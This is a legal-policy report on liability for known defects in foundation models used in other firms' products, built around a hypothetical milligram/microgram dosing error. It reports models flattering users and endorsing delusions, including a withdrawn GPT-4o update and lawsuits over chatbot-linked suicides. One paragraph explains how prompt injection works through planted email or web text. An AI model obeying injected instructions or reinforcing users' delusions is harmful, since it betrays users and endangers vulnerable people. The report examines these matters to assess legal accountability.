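# Liability for Known Defects in Foundation Models Built into Other Firms' Products

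## How foundation models enter other firms' products, and which liability law can reach them

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that a developer trains on broad data, including much of the text on the internet, and that other people adapt to many uses. Only a handful of companies train the most powerful ones. Many more firms rent or download foundation models and build them into customer-service agents, programming tools, health apps and other products, which then contain the models' flaws.

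Product liability law lets people injured by a defective product claim compensation from the firms that made or sold it. It developed around physical goods such as cars and bottled drinks. A foundation model's developer may know about a flaw that causes harm in another firm's product. Whether the prospect of having to compensate injured people pushes the developer to fix the flaw depends partly on who in the supply chain can notice and correct it, and partly on whether product liability law applies to models at all.

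### From developer to patient

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain with four positions. The developer creates and trains the model. An integrator (called a "deployer" in the paper) adapts it to a specific use, typically on a cloud provider's computers. The user gives questions or tasks to the finished product. The recipient experiences the result but has no part in producing it. One chain may contain several integrators, working in sequence or side by side, much as a car maker buys assemblies that contain parts from other firms.

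Suppose a developer supplies a model to firms that make apps for clinics and pharmacies (the integrators). Once in every 100,000 dosage questions, the model gives a drug dose in milligrams when it should be in micrograms. The integrators' apps send it 50 million dosage questions a year, so 500 answers a year contain this error. A nurse who asks a dosage question is the user, and the patient is the recipient.

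Developers, integrators and users each see only part of the problem. Reed and colleagues say that developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but do not know how others will use them. Integrators are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm happens. Users understand their own work best but may never hear of a weakness that a developer or integrator has found. In the dose example, suppose 1,000 integrators share the traffic equally. Each sends 50,000 dosage questions a year and gets one wrong answer every two years. Even a careful integrator is unlikely to find a pattern in errors that rare. The developer could find the pattern if it tested for the error or received the scattered complaints.

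Firms often keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely to protect commercial confidentiality, and some do not realise that they have created a risk. Other risks arise only when two firms' technologies are combined. For example, an integrator's app might strip the unit label from a drug record before passing the record to the model, and neither firm would see the danger by examining its own work.

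Who can repair the flaw depends on how the developer supplies the model. A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, and the integrator's product sends questions to it over the internet. The developer updates the model from time to time, can monitor how customers use it and can keep logs. If the developer corrects the dose error on its servers, the fix reaches every product that uses that version. The integrator can add instructions or checks around the model, or switch to a competitor, but it can change the model itself only as far as the developer lets customers retrain it.

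When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, control passes largely to the integrators. Each integrator has its own copy of the files and can retrain it or keep it unchanged for years. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it cannot replace the copies already in use or see what people do with them. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) observes that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show that the attacker used a particular openly released model, whereas a hosted model can leave a record of its use.

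### Negligence, strict liability and three kinds of defect

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Two forms of tort liability matter here, negligence and strict liability. In a negligence case, the claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. In a product case, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

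*From Dolls to Downloads* (Johnson, 2025) sets out the three groups into which US lawyers sort product claims. A manufacturing defect is a fault in one copy, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. A design defect is a flaw that every copy shares. Failure to warn means that the maker did not adequately tell people about a danger. The dose error belongs under design defect and failure to warn, because every copy of a given set of weights is the same and so carries the error. A model can also have a manufacturing defect, such as a corrupted file, but complaints about models are not usually about this kind of fault.

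Strict product liability is less strict than its name suggests. For design defects, many courts use a risk-utility test, in which the judge or jury weighs the danger of a design against its benefits and the cost of a safer one. Ramakrishnan points out that this test, like the test for inadequate warnings, is quite close to negligence. A patient injured by a known dose error that was affordable to fix would make much the same argument under either theory. But product liability reaches more defendants, because it extends to every business in the chain of distribution, including sellers who took every care. The jury also focuses on the finished product in a product liability claim, rather than on the developer's conduct as it would in a negligence claim.

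### Whether software is a product

Product liability applies only to products, and American courts have not agreed on whether software is one. Many start from the Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of US common law, which binds a court only where that court has adopted it. The current version defines products mainly as tangible things, but it also covers electricity and other intangibles when people distribute and use them much like physical goods.

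Several courts have treated software, or some of its features, as a product. In *Ameer v. Lyft* (2025), the Missouri Court of Appeals held that a ride-hailing app is a product. A federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). In 2023, a federal trial court in California, handling hundreds of claims that social media had injured children and teenagers, declined to classify whole platforms and assessed them feature by feature. According to Johnson, the court asked whether each function resembled tangible property or was closer to ideas and expression, and on that basis it let claims over many features proceed.

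California courts have not settled whether social media platforms are products. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), a state trial court held that they are not products under California law. In *Neville v. Snap*, another California court allowed parents to argue that Snapchat was a defective product after their children bought drugs through it and overdosed on fentanyl. The *Neville* court reasoned that strict product liability arose when mass production and chains of middlemen separated makers from buyers, and buyers could no longer judge whether goods were sound. Suppliers could remove defects and spread the cost of injuries through prices and insurance. This reasoning fits a patient and a model developer fairly well, since the patient will usually not know which company's model the clinic's app relies on.

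Ramakrishnan is open to treating models as products but thinks the case for doing so is weaker than many tort scholars suppose. Training finds a model's weights by automated trial and error, so a developer discovers much of the model's behaviour instead of designing it. If the real complaint is that the developer tested too little before release, asking a jury to consider "an alternative design" may distract it from that complaint. The dose error is also hard to classify under the feature-by-feature approach. A wrong dose is a failure of function, but the nurse receives it as words, which a defendant could argue are expression.

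These rulings do not yet establish a prevailing view. Most came early in a case and decided only that a claim could go forward. Judges still dismiss some claims under the First Amendment or under Section 230, the federal statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. *Ameer* concerned one kind of app, and according to Ramakrishnan, no state court has yet clearly resolved whether software in general is a product or a service.

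Negligence law can apply whether a model counts as a product, a service or neither, because anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes others a duty of reasonable care. The judge in the *Social Media Cases* who refused to call the platforms products still let the negligence claims continue. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, two boys died in a high-speed crash while using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, and their parents won the right to sue for negligent design. Ramakrishnan therefore calls ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

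A negligence claim is also difficult, because the claimant has to connect her injury to the careless part of what the developer did. If she alleges that the developer should have tested more, she has to show that more testing would have prevented her injury. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that the opacity of AI models makes this so hard that strict liability should replace negligence. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have long relaxed the proof of causation where it would defeat a whole class of deserving claimants. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a federal appeals court held that it was enough to show that the defendant's act was negligent because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that an accident of that kind then happened. Weil's objection is also weaker for a known defect. If the developer knew of the dose error and had a working remedy,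 the claimant does not have to guess what further tests would have found.

A more serious limit is that negligence law covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, though it covers bodily injury broadly. A patient who received a thousandfold overdose has a claim, but a customer defrauded by a malfunctioning sales agent may have none in negligence, even if the developer was careless.

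### Conduct that product liability leaves out

Suppose every American court agreed tomorrow that a model is a product. Some of what developers do would still fall outside product liability, because that law applies to harm from a product that somebody has sold or commercially distributed. Ramakrishnan works through the cases:

- A developer stores a model's weights carelessly, and an insider steals and misuses them.
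- A developer sends weights to a government body for testing without proper precautions, and an adversary intercepts them.
- A developer gives an unreleased model to an outside tester without checking the tester's security, and someone there steals it.
- A developer uses a model only inside its own business, for instance as a sales agent on message boards, and the agent encourages a stranger's delusions until he attacks his brother.
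- A developer publishes a model's weights for free, with no commercial motive, and the model induces a teenager to harm himself.

In each of these cases, negligence law can apply where product liability cannot. The free release is the least certain case, because a company may give model weights away to increase demand for something else it sells, and a court could well treat that as commercial distribution.

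Free release is also the gap that matters most for models inside other firms' products. An integrator might download weights that a university lab published without commercial purpose, then sell a dosage app built on them. The integrator is a commercial seller and may face product liability. The lab made the error and perhaps knew of it, but would be liable only in negligence. Theft and internal use are less relevant to integrators. None of the five cases covers the ordinary arrangement, in which an integrator pays for access to a hosted model. The only doubt in that arrangement is whether hosted software is a product or a service.

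Courts could close the gaps by defining distribution more broadly. Ramakrishnan advises against this because product liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution. If a free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who downloaded the model and put a small app online would be exposed to liability along with the developer. Courts would then need exceptions for hobbyists, and each exception would make the law less predictable.

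### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 product liability directive and lists software among products. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date slightly corrected in May 2026. Older national law still governs products that firms marketed up to that day, as the medical technology association BVMed (2026) explains for Germany. Developers often revise hosted models, so parties may well dispute which version counts as a new product.

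Liability under the Directive is strict. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The Directive covers only harm to natural persons, and that harm must be death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that the victim does not use exclusively for work, or loss of data that is not used professionally. The dose injuries therefore qualify, but a clinic's lost revenue does not. A manufacturer is generally not liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, unless it results from missing safety updates that were within the manufacturer's control.

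Under the Directive, a court also presumes a product defective if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Ramakrishnan would like American judges to add a similar doctrine to negligence. The Directive also contains a "development risk" defence for defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Member states may depart from it, and Finland does. A developer that has the dose error on its list of failure modes can hardly use the defence, even in member states that keep it.

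The European Union's text also treats some of Ramakrishnan's gaps differently. It covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, including model weights that a company releases for business reasons. It excludes free and open-source software from outside any commercial activity. Putting a product into service includes its first commercial use in the Union, and the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use. A developer could therefore be liable for using a model internally in Europe, though it would not be under American product law. A developer that carelessly stores an unreleased model is probably not liable, because the text exempts a manufacturer that neither marketed the product nor put it into service.

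Hosted models and released weights both raise the question of what counts as a product. The German government's bill, as published by the Deutscher Bundestag (the federal parliament), would treat software as a product however people supply or use it, and would cover makers of AI systems. That favours claims over hosted models. But according to BVMed's account, the bill excludes the mere content of digital files, such as e-books or bare source code. A file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, so a defendant might argue that it is excluded too. The argument looks weak where the developer supplies a working model, but no court has had the chance to rule on it.

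The Directive has no direct effect on private parties, so each member state has to write it into national law. The deadline is 9 December 2026, and many states will miss it. In August 2026, the law firm Reed Smith found that three of the 27 states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft legislation, seven were at an early stage and five had taken no known public steps (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany's parliament then passed the new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament only on 23 October, and no government bill had followed by 4 December. Unless a late state backdates its statute, people injured there will have to rely on the old law, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

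National fault-based rules, which differ from country to country, remain in force alongside the Directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make claims under these rules easier, then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with one of the parliamentarians who want a new proposal. Parliament is divided on the matter, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

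### What a repair is worth to the developer

Whichever of these laws applies, the economic case for liability is that it makes a firm count other people's injuries among its own costs. In the dose example, again with invented numbers, suppose one in twenty of the 500 wrong answers causes an injury, at an average cost of $2 million. That makes 25 injuries and $50 million of harm a year. If the developer can eliminate the error for $20 million a year, through extra training and an automatic check on units, the repair is worth making because it saves $30 million a year more than it costs.

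A purely self-interested developer does a different sum. It compares the cost of the repair with what it expects to pay in claims. Write *H* for the yearly harm, *p* for the share of that harm which leads to claims the developer pays, and *C* for the yearly cost of the repair. The developer makes the repair if

*p* × *H* > *C*.

If every injury led to a fully paid claim, *p* would be 1, and the developer would spend $20 million to fix the error rather than pay $50 million in claims. If only a tenth of the harm leads to paid claims, expected liability is $5 million, and the developer leaves the error in place. Fixing the error saves the developer money only when *p* is above 40 percent.

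The developer's decision to repair the error depends more on the size of *p* than on the choice between negligence and strict liability. At $20 million, the repair costs much less than the harm it prevents, so a court would probably find it unreasonable to leave the error alone, and the developer would be liable under either rule. If the repair cost $80 million, the developer would not make it under either rule. Patients would then still be compensated under strict liability, but probably not under negligence.

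The integrators cannot be expected to make up for a small *p* either. If 1,000 of them share the traffic equally, each accounts for $50,000 of the yearly harm. None would spend $20 million to prevent that, and if the model is hosted, none could alter its weights.

The developer can also influence *p* without repairing anything. Ramakrishnan warns that records of safety testing help claimants prove causation and show that the company knew of the risk, which also exposes it to punitive damages. A company that thinks only of its own costs therefore has some reason not to look for dose errors. It has a similar reason to release the model's weights instead of hosting it, because injuries are then harder to trace back to the company. Under negligence, a court can hold the riskier choice against the developer if there was no good reason for it, but strict liability does not provide this check. Real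 companies are not purely self-interested, and Ramakrishnan does not model them that way, but he thinks it equally unwise to assume that AI developers are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

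## What makes a failure mode a known defect

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a model goes wrong. It is a known defect if the law would count it as a defect and the developer knows or should know of it. A developer's general knowledge that its models make mistakes does not make each mistake a known defect. How much the developer knew about the failure mode affects whether an injured person can win a claim and how much the developer may have to pay.

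### Four things a developer can know

A developer can know that its model sometimes gives a wrong dose, how often this happens, what triggers the error and how to prevent it. The developer can easily know one of these without the others.

Suppose the unit error in the dose example occurs only when a drug record contains an unusual abbreviation for micrograms. One dosage question in 1,000 draws on such a record, and the model answers one in 100 of those questions wrongly, so the overall error rate is one in 100,000. A tester who doesn't know about the abbreviation has to try dosage questions at random. The chance of seeing no error in *n* questions is (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, so the tester needs about 300,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of catching the error. A tester who suspects the abbreviation can limit the test to records that contain it, and then needs only about 300 questions for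 the same chance.

Asking the model why it went wrong is not a reliable way to find the trigger. The model will give a plausible explanation, but Reed and colleagues point out that the explanation need not be true.

Developers' knowledge of real failure modes is just as uneven. Language models invent facts, such as court cases that never took place, because developers train them to produce likely text, and a false statement can look as likely as a true one. A developer can measure how often this happens by asking questions with known answers. But the rate depends heavily on the questions, so a score on a general-knowledge test is a poor guide to how often the model will invent drug doses. Developers know only roughly what triggers these errors (obscure subjects, for example, or questions that rest on a false assumption). They have partial remedies, such as letting the model look things up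 or training it to admit that it does not know, but that training can also make it decline questions it would have answered correctly.

Models may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, a weakness known as prompt injection. Developers know the trigger well, because the attacker has to put the text somewhere the model will read it. A complete remedy is harder, because the model receives the user's request and the attacker's text together and cannot reliably tell them apart. The failure rate is less informative than it is for accidental errors, because an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who sends 3,000 emails has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

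Developers know less about when a model will endorse a user's delusions. They know it can happen. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering and agreeable, and bereaved families have sued over suicides and killings that chatbots allegedly encouraged. But the problem may build up over weeks of conversation, which a short test will not reproduce, and testers cannot ethically expose ill people to a model that might make them worse. Training a model to disagree more often may help, but without a good way to measure the problem, the developer cannot tell how much.

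### What a developer should have known

In law, a company has actual knowledge of a danger if, for instance, its staff have seen it in test results or complaints, and constructive knowledge if a reasonable company in its position would have found out. Under an older version of the Restatement, a seller must warn of dangers it knows about or should know about "by the application of reasonable, developed human skill and foresight".

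In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) cites two California cases that show some of what this standard requires. In *Hilliard v. A.H. Robins* (1983), an appeals court expected the testing of a medical device to include long-term animal studies. In *West v. Johnson & Johnson* (1985), the court expected a tampon manufacturer to conduct follow-up studies after customers complained of toxic shock syndrome.

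By that standard, a developer that receives scattered reports of wrong doses should probably investigate. The investigation need not cost much. Testing the model on 300,000 questions would cost $30,000, assuming ten cents per question, including an automatic check of the units.

The developer has a better defence if it had no reason to think of drug doses. People use a general-purpose model for more tasks than any company can test. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. But a claimant ordinarily has to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact wrong answer. A developer that sells to clinics can foresee dosing mistakes without understanding how its model produces them.

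### What knowledge changes in court

A developer is liable in negligence only for risks that it could foresee, and evidence that it had measured the error rate makes it hard to deny that it could foresee the risk. In most states, liability for failure to warn also depends on knowledge, because a company cannot warn of a danger that it neither knew of nor could have discovered. However, Wagner cites a 1978 Pennsylvania decision that made a seller responsible for warning of risks whether or not it had reason to know of them.

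A developer that knows about a danger but not how to fix it may still be negligent. Weil argues that negligence law does not reach a failure that no reasonable precaution could have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that a jury can find the decision to release the model careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug company's duties as a continuum, from giving a warning, through giving a stronger one, to withdrawing a drug that the company knows or should know is too harmful for anyone. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had pleaded that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. A jury might well accept that defence for invented facts in a general assistant, which can be very useful despite them, and reject it for a model that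 the developer had promoted for drug dosing.

Actual knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish the defendant. They require outrageous conduct, which includes reckless indifference to the rights of others, and the modern standard covers conscious disregard of a known and substantial risk. A company does not consciously disregard a risk it merely should have discovered. General awareness that models make mistakes is probably not enough either. An internal report of 500 wrong doses a year, with a cost estimate for a repair that management turned down, would be much stronger evidence.

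Punitive damages can also make up for injuries that never lead to a claim. In the dose example, a developer that pays for only a tenth of the harm expects $5 million in claims and leaves the $20 million repair undone. Let *m* be the average ratio of punitive damages to compensation across all paid claims. The developer then expects to pay

$5 million × (1 + *m*),

so the repair saves it money once *m* is above 3. To make it bear the full $50 million of harm, *m* would have to be 9. The economist Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, argues along these lines that penalties should be higher where a company may be able to conceal its behaviour.

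The US Constitution limits punitive damages, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. If claimants can prove the developer's knowledge in only a quarter of paid claims, punitive damages in those claims would have to average more than 12 times compensation for the repair to save the developer money.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

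A developer can influence how often claimants are able to prove what it knew, since it decides what to investigate. Ramakrishnan's warning that liability discourages testing draws on work about toxic products by Wagner and by another legal scholar, Margaret Berger. The argument has six steps:

1. An injured person has to prove that the product can cause her kind of injury and that it did so in her case.
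2. The manufacturer can produce the necessary evidence more easily than anyone else, and often nobody else will.
3. If the manufacturer does no research, most injured people therefore cannot prove their claims.
4. If it does research and finds a danger, it creates evidence of causation and proof of its own knowledge, which may lead to punitive damages.
5. Careful research does not reliably protect the manufacturer from liability.
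6. A manufacturer that considers only its own costs will therefore choose not to look.

Wagner calls the two sides of this incentive "immunity for ignorance" and a "penalty for knowledge". She reported in 1997 that no toxicity research was available for more than 80 percent of the chemicals in commerce. Some states give manufacturers a defence if their research was state of the art, but others do not, and claimants usually control where the case is heard. Even where the defence exists, a jury may decide that the research fell slightly short. New Jersey's highest court allowed the defence for a drug in 1984 and refused it for asbestos two years later. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes companies that have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the research, particularly in biomedicine.

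Wagner limits the argument to harms that appear long after exposure and have several possible causes. The harm from a thousandfold overdose usually appears much sooner, and the clinic's records may include the dose. Outsiders can also test a hosted model by asking it questions, which is far easier than studying whether a chemical causes cancer. Each of those studies took the US government six to eight years. Ignorance would therefore protect a developer less in the dose example than it protected chemical companies.

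The argument fits delusions better. A user may have been ill before he used a chatbot, and the developer's records might be the only good evidence of whether its model tends to make such illnesses worse. Ramakrishnan also thinks the incentive not to look may be stronger for AI than for cars or chemicals, because regulators can demand safety information from carmakers and chemical companies. California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols, but these laws target catastrophes, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack by itself, and probably don't cover scattered dosing errors.

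### What might make looking worthwhile

A developer that looks for defects can cite its diligence in court. When Adam Raine's family sued OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, the company answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard. Such evidence helps most if the developer acted on what it found. A company that discovered 500 wrong doses a year and changed nothing can hardly cite the discovery as proof of care.

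Constructive knowledge also gives companies less reason to avoid testing, because a court can hold them responsible for what a reasonable test would have revealed. If managers suspected the dose error and cancelled the test for that reason, a jury might infer that they actually knew about it. Constructive knowledge helps the claimant prove fault, but she still has to show that the model caused her injury, unless the court relaxes that requirement as the judges did in *Zuchowicz*.

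Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injures someone and either did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the harm or did not employ independent investigators. They could also make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that any such change would fully remove the incentive not to look for harms, so he wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating properly.

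Some rules about evidence can help too. Under the European Union's new Directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence when ordered to. This duty covers evidence that the company has, so it deters hiding a test more than failing to run one. If the developer of a hosted model also had to keep records of the model's dosage questions and answers, an investigator could count the unit errors afterwards, even if the developer had never looked for them.

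### Publishing a list of weaknesses

Developers often release a new model with a safety report, sometimes called a system card, that describes test results and known weaknesses. A claimant can use the report to show that the developer knew of a weakness by a certain date, and she can quote it in her first court papers, before she has any right to see internal documents. If the developer left the weakness out of the report, the claimant can usually still demand the internal test results once an American lawsuit gets past its early stages. The developer will then look worse than if it had disclosed the weakness.

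How much a warning protects patients depends largely on its detail. A statement that the model can make mistakes gives a pharmacy nothing to act on, and it adds little to the case against the developer because everyone already knows it. A statement that the model confuses milligrams with micrograms when records use a certain abbreviation is much more useful to the pharmacy. It is also better evidence against a developer that then leaves the error uncorrected. A cautious lawyer for the developer might therefore prefer the vague statement, even though it protects patients less.

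### How juries treat a company that weighed the risk

Developers cannot repair every weakness, so they have to decide which repairs are worth the cost. Suppose a developer compares an $80 million repair with $50 million of yearly harm in a memo and decides against the repair. An injured patient's lawyer could later show that memo to a jury.

Ford wrote the most notorious memo of this kind in the 1970s. Its figures appear in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977). An $11 change to each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks would have cost about $137 million. Ford estimated that the change would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and the loss of 2,100 vehicles. It valued each death at $200,000 and the total benefit at $49.5 million. With the other figures unchanged, the benefit would have exceeded the cost if Ford had valued each death at more than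 about $690,000. Viscusi argues that Ford's value was much too low because it reflected what courts award families for lost income, not what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

The memo became linked to *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case in which a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died and her 13-year-old passenger was seriously injured. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. Viscusi, relying on Gary Schwartz's article *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), explains that the memo concerned fires in rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and that Ford prepared it because the government was planning a new safety rule. Lawyers and journalists nevertheless presented it as proof of Ford's callousness. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that juries punish cost-benefit analysis as such.

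A 1973 General Motors memo was more closely connected to the accident in question. Its author calculated that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu argued that the company could have removed the danger for $8.59 per car by moving the fuel tank. In 1999 a jury awarded them $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced. Jurors told reporters that the company had valued life too lightly. Viscusi agrees that it did. He calculates that, at $7 million per life, preventing the fires was worth $77 per car, so General Motors should have moved the tank. The jury may have been punishing the company for making the calculation at all, or for getting it wrong.

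To separate these explanations, Viscusi, in *Corporate risk analysis*, ran an experiment with 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a car company that had not spent $40 million on a safer electrical design, which would have prevented ten expected deaths at $4 million per life. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since corrected the problem in later cars. Participants received standard legal instructions and decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much. A second experiment, with 206 people, tested two more versions, shown in the last two rows below.

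| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No risk analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the level of court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
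| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the regulator's own method fared worst. Viscusi suspects that the $3 million figure acted as an anchor that participants felt they had to exceed to send a message. Explaining why companies do such analyses brought the median award back to where it was when the company had done no analysis.

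These results do not show that a company is better off not knowing about a risk. In the version without an analysis, the company suspected some risk but thought it insignificant, and most participants still wanted to punish it. None of the versions featured a company that had never suspected the danger, or one that had found it and removed it in time. Participants also paid little attention to whether the repair was worth its cost. When Viscusi lowered that cost to $1 million per life saved, 92 percent favoured punitive damages, but the median award was again $1 million.

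A survey also differs from a trial, where lawyers argue over the evidence and a judge can reduce the award. Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges were less prone than ordinary citizens to mistaken beliefs about risk. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published comment on the car experiment, MacCoun thought the result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes a related study in which Viscusi and Reid Hastie concluded that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages.

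Viscusi suspects that verdicts like these led American carmakers to stop putting safety trade-offs in writing. He found no such analysis in General Motors' report on its faulty ignition switches, though he concedes that nobody has shown the verdicts were the cause. He wants the law to protect companies that do sound risk analyses. For the dose error, such protection would matter mainly if the repair cost more than the harm it prevented. At $20 million, the repair would be justified under a sound analysis, and a developer that made the repair would face little risk from the memo.

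## Design defect: whether a safer model was possible

In a design defect case, the judge may ask jurors to compare the product with a safer version that the company could have made, and to decide whether the extra safety was worth its cost. Jurors resent this kind of calculation when they see it in a company's memo. Some courts ask instead whether the product was as safe as its users expected, and some let the claimant rely on either test. The choice of test can decide a case about a known defect, because a model can be less safe than its users expected even when nobody could have built a safer one at an acceptable cost.

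### Two tests for a defective design

California uses both tests, and a claimant needs to satisfy only one. The state's Supreme Court set them out in *Barker v. Lull* (1978).

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect during foreseeable use. According to the notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction on this test, the judge first decides whether ordinary consumers can form minimum expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances of the accident. The test can apply to a very complicated product if consumers can tell that this particular failure was unacceptable. If it applies, the company may not use expert evidence that the design's benefits outweigh its risks as a defense, and it does not matter what scientists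 knew about the danger.

A thousandfold overdose should meet this test fairly easily. Most jurors have never used a dosage app, but experts may testify about what a specialised group of users expects, and nurses presumably expect the right unit. The test also protects the patient, because California treats anyone whose injury was foreseeable as a user of the product. Other courts have given less protection to people who did not use the product themselves. Ramakrishnan cites *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), in which a federal appeals court rejected a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer over a bomb made from its product. The claimant could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

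The test is less useful against well-known failures. Most people who use a general assistant know that it sometimes invents facts, so a developer can argue that an invented fact is roughly what they expected.

California calls its version of the risk-utility test "risk-benefit". Under the 2026 jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, the claimant has to prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that she suffered harm, and that the design was a substantial factor in causing it. She then wins unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider:

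- how serious the potential harm is;
- how likely it is;
- whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product;
- what that design would have cost;
- what disadvantages it would have had; and
- any other factor that is relevant to the case.

This burden of proof greatly helps claimants when the product is a model. Often the only way to learn what different training would have done is to train the model that way, and few people other than the developer can afford to. If neither side can show what would have happened, the developer loses in California. Under the current Restatement the claimant loses, because she has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. In New Jersey, under the New Jersey Courts' model jury charge, jurors must also decide whether a technically possible alternative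 was reasonable in the circumstances. Nevada, by contrast, has long relied on consumer expectations, according to a judgment in a case against Ford included in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law school casebook chapter.

According to Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, a practitioner's guide, the risk-benefit test is harder for claimants than the consumer-expectations test, even with California's burden of proof. Jurors who apply the consumer-expectations test can draw on their own experience and on hindsight.

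### What the safer model might have been

A claimant can propose several alternative designs, even though a trained model has no blueprint for an engineer to revise. The developer could have trained the model differently, for instance on more drug records that use the troublesome abbreviation. That would correct the model's weights but could unpredictably change its other behavior. Or the developer could have added an output filter, a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it and blocks doses far outside a drug's normal range. Engineers can test a filter on its own, though it will also block some unusual doses that a doctor intended.

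The cheapest alternative is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The developer might instruct the model to always copy the unit exactly as it appears in the record. Models do not follow such instructions every time, so the claimant would need test results to show that the change worked. Ramakrishnan accepts that a system prompt can count as part of a model's design. His example is a prompt that placed great weight on pleasing the user, which might explain why the model endorsed someone's delusions.

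Filters and system prompts work best for hosted models. A developer that releases weights can supply both, but an integrator can leave them out.

An older version of the model can be a very convincing alternative design, because the developer can hardly say it was infeasible. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, it went back to a version it had supplied only days before. However, older versions usually lack other improvements, and a jury would have to count that as a disadvantage.

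The developer could also have stopped anyone from using the model for dosing, but in the dose example this would be far too expensive. If each answer is worth $20 to a clinic, refusing all 50 million questions would cost clinics $1 billion a year to prevent $50 million of harm.

A narrower permitted use is easier to justify where a less risky kind of tool can do the job. *When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) discusses CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters legal research product that fabricated quotations and misrepresented what judges had decided. In April 2026 a federal appeals court removed the lawyer who had used it from a poor defendant's appeal and denied him his fee, but nobody brought proceedings against Thomson Reuters. The article proposes that choosing a generative model for high-stakes legal research can itself be a design defect. An obvious alternative would be a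 tool that only retrieves passages from real judgments. But product liability ordinarily requires physical injury or property damage, and the losses in that case were the lawyer's fee and the defendant's change of lawyer.

Claimants will rarely succeed by arguing that the developer should not have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan notes that courts are generally unwilling to find a product defective if it has no safer alternative, unless its social value is very low, which is hard to say of a general assistant.

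### Weighing the dose error

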